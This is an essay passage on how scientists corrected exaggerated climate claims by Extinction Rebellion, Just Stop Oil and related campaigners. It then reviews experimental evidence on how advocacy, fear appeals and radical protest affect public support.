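The biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA could withdraw part of it by relaxing the rules for their own laboratories, but climate scientists have no such rules to relax. They can object when campaigners overstate their findings, but campaigners choose their own slogans. Since 2018, scientists have tried to correct three famous claims: that the world had 12 years left, that billions of people would die, and that society would inevitably collapse.

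Much of the argument took place in Britain and concerned Extinction Rebellion, which launched in October 2018 and blocked roads and bridges in London the following April. Police arrested more than 1,000 people. The movement wanted the government to tell the truth about the emergency, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly. Many people who worked on climate change were delighted, so scientists who corrected the movement were often correcting people they admired. A writer on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, compared the protesters to Tolkien's hobbits rising up to save the Shire.

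### Twelve years

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. In modelled emissions scenarios that kept to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached zero around 2050 (IPCC, 2018). The panel also estimated that the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate.

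Either finding could be the source of "12 years", since 2030 was 12 years away, but neither gave a date for a catastrophe. The emissions figure is a milestone for staying below 1.5°C, and missing it would mean cutting emissions faster afterwards or accepting more warming. The year 2030 was also only the early end of the range for reaching 1.5°C, and the late end was 34 years away. It is as if the dam engineers had said that the owner must lower the water by March to be ready for the spring floods, and a leaflet had said that the dam would burst in March.

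Journalists made the change before most campaigners did. According to *Twelve years to climate disaster?*, from Oxford University's Futuremakers podcast, the public learned of the report through news stories saying only 12 years remained to limit a catastrophe. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said nobody should have taken this literally.

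Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the report, objected that spring after speaking to teenagers on a climate strike. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019) supported the strikes and thought the teenagers were right to be angry. He had spent several days explaining to government delegates exactly what the panel could say about how close the world was to 1.5°C. He complained that slogan writers did not make clear whether chaos would arrive after 12 years or people had 12 years to avert it, and he called both versions misleading. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) quotes his plea: "Please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030." He wrote that bad things were already happening and that every half a degree mattered.

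Allen also called climate change a "festering injustice", compared the fossil fuel industry to slavery, and wanted people to discuss who would pay for the clean-up. Tax Research UK's *Why Myles Allen is wrong* (2019), a campaigner's reply, criticised him for treating the crisis as a matter of finance and for ignoring tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as melting continues by itself. Such thresholds may well exist, but nobody knew of one due in 2030, so they did not justify the slogan. Allen published his correction together with a disputed remedy, which made it easier for readers who disliked the remedy to dismiss the correction.

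The slogan survived, and in July 2019 the BBC ran the headline "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months". No single group owned the slogan, so Allen had nobody to ask for a new text. Some academics wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline, and Jim Skea came close to doing so when he became its chair in July 2023. Skea, who had co-chaired one of the panel's working groups when it produced the 2018 report, used his first interviews with German media to caution against apocalyptic wording. "The world won't end if it warms by more than 1.5 degrees," he said, although it would be more dangerous, and he added that constant talk of extinction paralyses people. He did not name a group or a slogan, and anyone who wanted to play down the danger could quote the reassurance and leave out the warning.

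Future Earth's article also reported a fear that sceptics would exploit the deadline if 2030 arrived and people were more or less safe. That date is now a little over three years away and emissions are still higher than in 2010, so the world will almost certainly miss its emissions milestone. In January 2031, sceptics will be able to say truthfully that the world has not ended, even if heatwaves have killed many people by then.

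### Six billion deaths

In August 2019 Roger Hallam, one of Extinction Rebellion's founders, warned on the BBC interview programme HARDtalk of "the slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century" (BBC World News, 2019). He said that this was the scientific prediction but named no study. When the presenter, Stephen Sackur, objected that he was adding a political interpretation to the science, Hallam denied it and compared himself to a doctor showing a patient an X-ray. He also defended the 2025 target. When Sackur told him that the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British organisation sympathetic to much of his message, thought the target technically, economically and politically impossible, Hallam replied that the organisation was wrong.

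Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* collected comments from four researchers on Hallam's claim of six billion deaths. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture, found it hard to see how food shortages could kill more than tens of millions of people, or at most the low hundreds of millions, even in the worst case. She added that tens of millions of deaths would still be gravely alarming. Patrick Brown called the claim wild speculation. Ken Caldeira knew of no good published analysis that gave it any substantial likelihood. Peter Kalmus, a data scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, agreed that science did not predict six billion deaths, but he could not rule them out, particularly if climate change led to nuclear war. He thought Hallam might have meant the number as an illustration, and judged the claim "unrateable".

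A year later, Extinction Rebellion's *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020) explained where the number came from. *The Guardian* had quoted Johan Rockström, the director of a leading German climate institute, as doubting that a world 4°C warmer could support "a billion people or even half of that". Rockström had said "eight billion", but the journalist heard "a billion". The explanation fits the interview, in which Hallam said that the world's population, then about 7.7 billion, might fall to only a billion.

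After the broadcast, the newspaper corrected the quotation at Rockström's request. The corrected version would not have backed Hallam's claim either, because Rockström was giving an opinion about how many people a much hotter planet could support, whereas Hallam announced a scientific prediction of how many would die by 2100.

In the meantime, Extinction Rebellion's spokespeople had to answer questions about the number. On 9 October 2019, Andrew Neil questioned Zion Lights about it on the BBC. *Testing XR's claims*, a post on a University of Bath blog, describes Neil as the stronger of the two in the interview. Lights admitted that scientists disputed such claims but still said that the deaths would happen. In a later interview with Human Progress, she said she had felt pressure to defend Hallam's figure and that her training had not covered questions about energy or transport.

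Lights left the movement and joined Environmental Progress, a group that campaigns for nuclear power. In its 2020 statement, Extinction Rebellion complained that she and others had repeatedly used the six billion figure to damage its credibility. It admitted that people had been right to question the number, but used most of the statement to attack Lights and her employer. It then argued that the prospect was horrifying whether one billion or six billion people died, which is true but does not excuse a spokesman for presenting the wrong number as science.

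### "Inevitable" and "runaway"

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, was not a climate scientist. In the acknowledgments of the revised version of his best-known paper, *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2020) recalls that he had not reviewed climate science since he was at Cambridge in 1994. Two journal reviewers had asked for major revisions that he thought conflicted with the paper's aim, so he published it himself in 2018. In it, he told readers to rethink their lives in the face of an "inevitable" near-term collapse of society. According to The Ecologist's *Is Deep Adaptation flawed science?*, the paper became popular and Extinction Rebellion gave it a platform.

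In July 2020 Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), three young researchers who belonged to Extinction Rebellion and other climate movements, replied to Jem Bendell in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. They argued that it was wrong to say that runaway climate change, meaning warming that feeds itself whatever people do, had already made collapse inevitable. They also thought the claim undermined the movement. In a summary on openDemocracy, they still called some form of collapse plausible if governments failed to act, and said the crisis was serious enough to justify mass non-violent disruption.

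Bendell published notes on their essay, in which he called "doomism" an undefined, pejorative label and argued that the end of industrial consumer societies would not be doom for the hundreds of millions of people who suffer under them. He released the revised paper later that month. In the abstract, he now told readers to reassess their lives in the face of "what I believe to be" an inevitable collapse, which presented collapse as his opinion rather than a finding but left his conclusion unchanged. In a later essay, *Staying Curious During Collapse*, he said that his critics had attacked a straw man. He also pointed out that Thomas Nicholas was affiliated with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and recalled arguing with Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, that the nuclear industry has an interest in marginalising alarming readings of climate science. Nicholas's affiliation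 may be a reason to check his claims carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether warming has run away.

The correction may also have had little to do with what many of Bendell's readers valued. A scholar of religion argued in *Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020) that Deep Adaptation was a spiritual movement, and that people who attacked or defended it with evidence could lose sight of this. People who joined for help with grief have little reason to leave over an error about methane.

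Extinction Rebellion ends its press releases with a standard paragraph about the emergency, and it changed that paragraph between 27 August and 16 September 2020.

| | 27 August 2020 | 16 September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | "abrupt, runaway" | "increasingly rapid" |
| Collapse and mass death without rapid action | "seen as inevitable by scientists and other credible voices" | What 4°C of warming "implies" |
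| Human extinction | "also a possibility" | Not mentioned |
| Demand for net zero | By 2025 | By 2025 |

The new paragraph dropped "runaway" and "inevitable", the two words that Nicholas and colleagues had attacked two months earlier, and no longer attributed the prediction to scientists. This is the clearest sign of a correction reaching a movement in any of these disputes, but other people had been pressing the movement too. In August *The Times* reported that Extinction Rebellion had removed baseless warnings from a film, and Lights was criticising the movement in the press. Without the movement's internal emails, nobody can say which of these led to the rewrite.

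The movement's public reply to *The Times* would have given scientists little encouragement. In *Time(s) to stop misleading the public* (2020), Extinction Rebellion accused the newspaper of sowing doubt and did not deny having cut the film. But it also put two questions to Stephan Harrison, one of the academics *The Times* had quoted, and printed his answers. He thought 4°C of warming was "quite likely" to be incompatible with an organised global community. Asked whether it would put billions of lives at risk, he said he was not sure, but it was "not beyond the bounds of possibility".

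According to a 2020 essay on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, most scientists had been so busy dealing with people who deny climate change that they had not foreseen well-intentioned misuse of their work. That oversight was understandable in 2018, but scientists could no longer claim to be surprised once activists had predicted six billion deaths and inevitable collapse.

### Scientists who joined and scientists who objected

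In October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion's first big protests, nearly 100 academics signed a letter in *The Guardian* supporting the group. A year later, two months after Hallam's interview, some 400 scientists endorsed non-violent civil disobedience, and a group of them in white coats read out the declaration near London's Science Museum. Signers who rejected Hallam's figure could have asked for a note saying so, as two signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto did for their own reservations.

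Others founded Scientist Rebellion, whose members break the law themselves, for the reasons Capstick and colleagues set out. The group said that more than 1,000 scientists in some 25 countries took part in its protests in April 2022. Police arrested Kalmus, who had declined to rate Hallam's claim, after he chained himself to the door of a JPMorgan Chase building in Los Angeles.

Some supporters objected to the tactics instead. In 2019 Hallam backed a plan to close Heathrow Airport by flying drones nearby. Simon McKibbin, a Cambridge lecturer who had joined Extinction Rebellion, left because he thought the plan put people at risk and was inconsistent with non-violence.

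Scientists' views of the claims therefore did not predict their views of the tactics. Nicholas and colleagues wanted disruption without exaggeration. Allen supported school strikes, which hurt nobody, but not the slogan. Bill McGuire, an emeritus professor of geophysical and climate hazards, later appeared beside Hallam and repeated one of his figures. Scientists in the same department could have honestly disagreed about whether they supported the movement.

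### Prison, retreat and return

At the start of 2023 Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic, at least for a while, and try to attract larger crowds. By then Hallam had moved on to Just Stop Oil, a group he helped found in 2022 to press the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Its supporters blocked roads, threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting and climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London.

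Courts punished the activists severely. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison, and four others to four years each, for planning the M25 protests on a video call. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled on appeals from sixteen climate protesters and shortened six of their sentences, including Hallam's, which it cut to four years.

After an earlier 109 days in custody, Hallam still predicted in Novara Media's interview *Billions Will Die If They Don't Listen to Us* (2023) that political systems would collapse within ten years under pressure from hundreds of millions of climate refugees.

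Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it was "hanging up the hi-vis" and held its last march that April, saying it had won because the government had committed to ending new licences. It returned after the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the possibility of more drilling in the North Sea. Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* reports that around 60 people blocked a road outside Parliament on 2 September 2026, and that the group now wants an end to fossil fuel extraction. By its own account, the group stopped and restarted because of government policy, and scientists' objections played no part. Long prison sentences may also have made it harder to find volunteers, though a campaign group has little reason to admit this.

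Some protesters took scientists' work into court. In September 2026 two young men received suspended sentences for spraying Oxford's Radcliffe Camera, an eighteenth-century library, with orange paint in 2023. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), they had carried an academic paper warning that climate change could threaten organised society, including universities, and the jury had a copy. One of the men urged the jurors to read it. The judge told the jurors the case was not about whether his beliefs on climate change were right. In 2025, 143 staff, students and alumni of the university had signed a letter calling the protest justified.

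Two months later, a London jury cleared five Extinction Rebellion activists, one of them a cancer biologist, of conspiring to damage the headquarters of Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers during the heatwave of July 2022. One defendant said the prosecution had no evidence of a conspiracy, so the verdict need not mean the jurors approved of breaking windows. Extinction Rebellion's press release, *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026), cites official estimates of about 2,900 heat deaths in 2022 and more than 5,200 in 2026. These figures are about a million times smaller than Hallam's and much harder to dispute.

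### Four billion deaths

Hallam had found another large number, which came from *Planetary Solvency*. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, Britain's professional body for people who estimate financial risks, published this report with University of Exeter researchers in January 2025. It proposed a dashboard for tracking climate risk. A table in its appendix defined the levels of risk, and put "more than 4 billion deaths" next to 3°C of warming and "more than 2 billion" next to 2°C. *Planetary Solvency* described the table as illustrative and not a prediction, but *The Guardian* reported that there could be more than four billion deaths.

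In March 2026 Hallam launched a campaign called 4 Billion Dead, and McGuire joined him at the event. Some sympathisers were uneasy. In *4BD Launch Event*, Simmens (2026) praised Hallam's courage and invited fellow campaigners to watch, but admitted to not being "a big fan of making claims like that".

In *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (2026), David Spratt, an Australian writer who has long warned that official bodies understate climate risks, tried to trace the source of the figure. He reports that a colleague heard it came from a paper called *Climate Endgame*, but that its lead author, Luke Kemp, denied making any forecast of deaths. Spratt thinks the actuaries probably took their estimates of economic loss and reused the percentages for deaths. The table pairs a 25 per cent loss of output with two billion deaths, a quarter of humanity, and a 50 per cent loss with four billion,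 or half.

That would be a bad way to estimate deaths, since American output fell by about 30 per cent between 1929 and 1933 and the death rate did not rise. Spratt also checked whether the numbers were plausible. If 3°C is about 50 years away, four billion deaths by then would mean 80 million a year from climate change alone, compared with about 60 million a year from all causes now.

Spratt thinks that billions of deaths are a reasonable worst case, perhaps over many centuries, and he extends another team's method to estimate 450 million to 4.5 billion deaths at 3°C. But he objects to calling a placeholder a forecast. The team that wrote the report had told people privately that the numbers "are absolutely NOT forecasts or predictions". Spratt passed this on to people working on 4 Billion Dead, "but the die had been cast".

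David Armstrong McKay, a geographer at the University of Sussex, published a second correction the next day. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), he says one of the report's authors confirmed to him that the death figures were not based on any scientific analysis. He thinks many people had misread the table in good faith, since newspapers had presented the numbers as estimates. By then, the veteran environmentalist Jonathon Porritt had repeated the claim and, according to Hallam, a court trying Just Stop Oil activists had accepted it as an "agreed fact".

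After both corrections, Hallam (2026) still wrote in *The 4 Billion Dead September International Public Call*, an invitation to a public call on 21 September, that the insurance industry had predicted at least four billion deaths at 3°C. He also wrote that the coming heat would get worse: "Not might. Will." The campaign's home page that autumn, 4 Billion Dead's *There are no words*, was more careful and described 3°C as a level of heat that puts billions of lives "at risk". But it also reproduced the actuaries' table, and the campaign's name, which appeared on every page, repeated the old claim.

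When critics have challenged his numbers, Hallam has sometimes supplied new arithmetic. In his newsletter essay *Counting The Dead*, he defended the claim that 2°C of warming would kill a billion people. He began with a billion refugees and thought it reasonable to expect fascist governments to kill a tenth of them. That makes 100 million deaths, so he needed further assumptions to reach a billion. Somebody who has already decided on a number can look for another source when a fact-checker shows that the first one does not contain it.

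### Which corrections worked

| Claim | Who corrected it | What campaigners did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | Allen, and later Skea in general terms | Carried on, along with journalists |
| Six billion deaths | Science Feedback's reviewers; Rockström, through *The Guardian* | Extinction Rebellion explained the misquotation a year later; Hallam moved on to other numbers |
| Inevitable collapse | Nicholas and colleagues | Extinction Rebellion dropped "inevitable" and "runaway"; Bendell called it his belief |
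| Four billion deaths | Spratt and Armstrong McKay | Hallam repeated it; the website also spoke of lives "at risk" |

Whether a movement accepts a correction seems to depend more on how much it would have to change than on whether the critic supports it. The critics with the best result belonged to the movement, but Spratt was also an ally who spoke to the campaigners directly, and he had less success. Extinction Rebellion could quickly rewrite a paragraph at the foot of its press releases, and few supporters would notice, whereas 4 Billion Dead would have to change its name. Extinction Rebellion also kept the 2025 target, one of its three demands, although people sympathetic to the movement had called it impossible.

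The timing of a correction therefore matters. The actuaries' table was public for 14 months before Hallam launched a campaign named after it. If the actuaries had publicly told *The Guardian* in January 2025 that the numbers were not estimates, they might have kept the campaign from taking that name, or at least left its founders without an excuse. Instead they gave their clearest denial in private, a year and a half later. Labelling the table was not enough, because people share a picture of a table and remember its biggest number. Rockström did better by asking the newspaper for a correction, although the interview had already been published.

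Scientists sometimes hesitate to correct a movement because opponents may use the correction. This worry is reasonable, and *The Times* did quote scientists against Extinction Rebellion. But the group's critics repeatedly used the six billion figure itself, which they could have attacked without any help from scientists. Opponents can keep using a false number for as long as it circulates. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, adds that such numbers may discourage supporters from acting, because they may feel that mass death is already certain. He points to many better-established reasons to act, including drought, extreme heat and economic damage.

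### How to measure it properly

Four disputes cannot show how often corrections work. They are famous partly because the claims were outrageous, and a scientist who quietly persuades a local group to fix a leaflet does not make the news. Campaigners also drop old slogans without being corrected. Suppose 40 per cent of corrected claims disappear from a movement's materials within six months, but 35 per cent of uncorrected ones do too. Corrections would then explain only five of those 40 percentage points.

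Researchers could start by collecting several movements' web pages, press releases and speeches over some years and listing every claim that cites science. Coders who do not know the dates would record how confidently each claim is stated, what deadline it gives and whom it cites. Researchers could then compare corrected claims with similar uncorrected ones. The comparison would still be imperfect, because scientists tend to correct a claim at the height of its fame, when it is about to fade from the news anyway.

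An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers would find local groups whose leaflets contain the same error and randomly choose half to receive a correction from a scientist. The other half would get it three months later, so that nobody stayed misinformed for long. Suppose that after three months, 50 per cent of groups would still be using the error without a correction, and 30 per cent with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the researchers would need about 90 groups in each half. They would probably have to recruit from several movements, and to assign whole regions together because neighbouring groups share leaflets.

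With more groups, the researchers could also vary who sends the letter, so that some groups hear from a scientist who belongs to the movement and others from one who doesn't. Some letters could include a replacement sentence for the group to print. Finally, the researchers should search newspapers and sceptical websites to find out whether opponents quote the errors or the corrections more.

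## Whether advocacy, protest and fear cost scientists support: the experiments

Scientists who hesitate to join or criticise a campaign are usually relying on a guess about how the public will react. Psychologists and political scientists have tested several of these guesses. In most of their studies, researchers randomly assign volunteers to read different versions of an invented post, headline or news report, then compare the groups' average answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so a difference between the averages should come from the text.

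### A scientist who recommends a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Wilson was fictional, as a member of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the posts represented six levels of advocacy. Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* adds that people grew more suspicious of him only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants.

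This result does not show that advocacy is safe. If the researchers divided their 1,235 participants evenly, about 200 people read each version. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), so a smaller loss could easily have escaped notice. Wilson also had no history and no enemies, whereas Rowland campaigned for years and fellow chemists, whom this experiment did not study, stopped inviting him to speak. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, who welcomed the findings but warned against treating them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking of the consequences. A Facebook post is also much milder advocacy than chaining oneself to a bank, and the experiment cannot predict how people judge a scientist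 who gets arrested.

The nuclear result suggests that which remedy scientists recommend matters more than whether they recommend one. If so, a campaign can damage scientists' credibility by associating them with a remedy that many people dislike. Townspeople who believed that the dam engineers wanted every dam demolished would judge them for that demand, even though the engineers had said nothing about policy.

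### Frightening people, with and without a remedy

A fear appeal describes a danger and the harm that will follow if people ignore its advice. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples containing 27,372 people. Those who received the more frightening message moved towards its advice by an average of 0.29 standard deviations more than people who received a milder message or none. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the second about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if fear had no effect.

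Some psychologists predicted that fear would backfire unless the message also reassured people that the advice works or that they can follow it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without this reassurance still persuaded people, but about half as much. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, then examined the two kinds of reassurance separately, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. The figures below are average effects in standard deviations.

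| Reassurance | Message includes it | Message leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| "This will work" (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| "You can do this" (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the remedy works therefore seems to help, while telling them that it is easy does not. The second analysis is not independent of the first, because it reused many of the same studies and Dolores Albarracín worked on both. Most of the studies also did not randomly assign which messages contained reassurance, so the reassuring messages may have been better in other ways. Only one study in the second database varied the two kinds of reassurance separately and measured what people did or intended to do.

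Making a moderately frightening message more frightening does not seem to help. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison of highly and moderately frightening messages, the difference in effect was -0.05, close to zero. But the margin of error ran from -0.34 to 0.24, which includes both a useful gain and a real loss. This evidence fits the office manager's advice to an atomic scientist to "scare them a little" better than it fits the editor's wish to be as sensational as possible.

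These findings come mostly from health campaigns, which give advice that one person can follow alone, such as getting a tetanus vaccination. Preventing a flood by repairing a dam takes many people. Results for wider problems are less certain. Tannenbaum and colleagues report an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment or society, while Bigsby and Albarracín report 0.06, and each figure rests on about a dozen comparisons. Persuasion also may not lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured what people did. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

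All these studies measure how far people moved towards the advice in the message, which also limits their use to scientists whose warnings others take up. If the atomic scientists had tested a lecture that described a ruined city and recommended international control, a listener who went home wanting more bombs would have counted only as unpersuaded. The finding that fear rarely backfires is therefore compatible with Rabinowitch's complaint that frightened people chose a different remedy. A warning that recommends nothing cannot be tested in the usual way, because it gives people no advice to follow.

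The engineers can still use the result about remedies by saying that the regulator has the power to order the reservoir lowered, and that lowering it would cut the danger within days. Based on the figures above, this should persuade more people than assuring residents that writing to the regulator is easy.

### Headlines about human extinction

Critics of warnings about AI sometimes say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines.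 For the study, ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where participants who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was slightly positive and could easily have been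 chance. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual test by luck.

People in every group thought present harms more likely than extinction, so scientists who warn about extinction need not expect a typical reader to stop caring about misinformation. But the experiments do not show whether legislators or newspapers become distracted. A parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between dangers that a reader can rate highly at the same time. Participants also saw the headlines only once, so their answers cannot show what years of such coverage would do.

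### A moderate group beside a radical one

Scientists who choose their words carefully may still lose support because of the people they are associated with. Sociologists use the term radical flank effect for the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing. A group that lobbies politicians may look reasonable next to people who smash windows, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or the public may not distinguish between the two and blame both, which psychologists call assimilation.

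Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments. Volunteers first read about one organisation, whose tactics and demands varied, and then about a second, whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, with 1,656 people, the second organisation was Global Warming Warning. It taught the public about the scientific consensus, lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations, so it resembled a group of scientists giving a warning. Depending on the version volunteers read, the first organisation either held marches and teach-ins or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

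Global Warming Warning received more support when it was presented alongside stone-throwers than alongside peaceful marchers, averaging 73.2 out of 100 against 69.3. People were also more willing to sign its petition or attend its events, at 53.1 against 48.9. In an animal rights experiment with 1,116 people, another group's radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. Both gains in support were small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Support for the radical animal rights group itself fell by much more, 0.95 points.

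The moderate group seems to have gained support by contrast with the stone-throwers. After reading about them, people rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, felt more in common with the group and supported it more. The researchers measured these responses but did not vary each one separately, so some people may have felt closer to the group because they already supported it.

The demands mattered far less than the tactics. Some volunteers read that the first organisation wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. This made no significant difference to any rating of Global Warming Warning. The result might reassure scientists when a campaign shortens their deadline, but the experiment did not test the kind of association made at the dam, where the campaign printed the engineers' names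 on its own leaflet. The two organisations in the experiment had separate names, and neither claimed the other's support.

Several other things could turn contrast into blame. The volunteers read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which favours comparison. In ordinary life, people might hear about the stones in March and the scientists in June, and remember climate activists only as violent. Opponents also work to link the groups, as the dam's owner would. Simpson and colleagues found some evidence of blame in their own data. After they allowed for how much support people thought the moderate group had from others, the effect of the radical tactics on support turned negative.

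Other researchers have found weaker effects or none. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people read fake newspaper articles about protests against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and 455 people read fake articles about protests against fracking in the United States. A radical wing raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions did not raise support for a more moderate climate group.

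In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25 in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and identified with it more. Studying real protests is more realistic than asking people to read an invented article, but participants weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protests. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard about both Just Stop Oil and the UN climate conference then under way in Egypt, and either could have increased their support for Friends of the Earth.

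These studies suggest that those who issue warnings lose little support by association with a radical group when the public can see that they are separate and use different tactics, and they may even gain slightly. That is no reason to welcome violence, which harms people whatever its effect on public support. The evidence is about organisations, and a named scientist whose words appear on a radical group's banner may fare worse.

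Disavowing radicals might protect such a scientist, but these experiments did not test this. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates who distance themselves from radicals could strengthen the contrast between them, but the moderate groups in their experiments did not mention the radicals. Kotcher's volunteers read one post by Wilson, and there was no campaign for him to disavow.

A direct test of disavowal would not be hard to design. All participants would read Wilson's warning and a report that protesters quoting it had damaged a building. In one version he would say nothing, in another he would condemn the damage, and in a third he would condemn the damage and repeat the warning. Researchers would ask participants how much they trusted him and how dangerous they thought the problem was, since a disavowal could repair his reputation while weakening his warning. To detect an effect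 as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, the researchers would need about 800 people for each version.

### Whether protest helps the cause

A movement can set back scientists' goals without harming their reputations. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff call this the activist's dilemma. In their six experiments, as described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, protests that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive made them identify less with causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. In the French experiment, people who read about extreme climate protests were also less willing than a control group to join the movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the drop was larger for more extreme protests.

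But two teams found no damage to the cause. Simpson and colleagues saw no fall in support for climate policies after their volunteers read about the stone-throwers. Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK to judge peaceful rallies and blockades with spray paint, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The disruptive protests could turn people against the protesters, but the researchers found no evidence that these protests reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Their samples were far smaller than the French one, so they could have missed a modest loss of support.

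Surveys around real protests are more encouraging. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes* (2024) compared people in Germany who happened to be interviewed just before a climate protest with people interviewed just after, 24,535 in all. The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests. The increase was largest where concern had been low, and no subgroup became significantly less concerned. The protests included demonstrations and confrontational civil disobedience.

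In Britain, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against net zero policies, but that its effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were more ambiguous. Another British study, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, showed participants real newspaper articles about activists. The researchers leaned towards thinking the activism worthwhile because of its effect on support for policies. They worried less about its effect on whether people saw themselves as environmentalists, because they suspected that many participants meant only that they were unlike the activists in the articles.

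The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Experiments mostly record an immediate reaction to a description of a protest. Surveys taken in the days after a protest also reflect what it led people to read and talk about, including the original danger. Protest may therefore spread a warning fairly well while doing little to build support for a remedy. After a blockade at the dam, the engineers might find more residents worried about the seepage but fewer willing to join a committee asking for new drains.

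Scientists who share a cause with disruptive protesters can try to keep attention on that cause. University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, summarising a 2025 review of the research, suggests that radical and moderate groups may both benefit from stressing the same grievances. This fits with Simpson and colleagues' advice that moderates should differ visibly from radicals in their tactics. The engineers could talk about the same seepage as the protesters at the gates while making clear that they are not taking part in the protest.

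### Why averages say little about violence

These experiments don't show whether a warning might prompt someone to commit arson. As with the surveys on support for political violence, the average response can stay the same while one person becomes dangerous, and that person may never volunteer for a study or answer its questions honestly.

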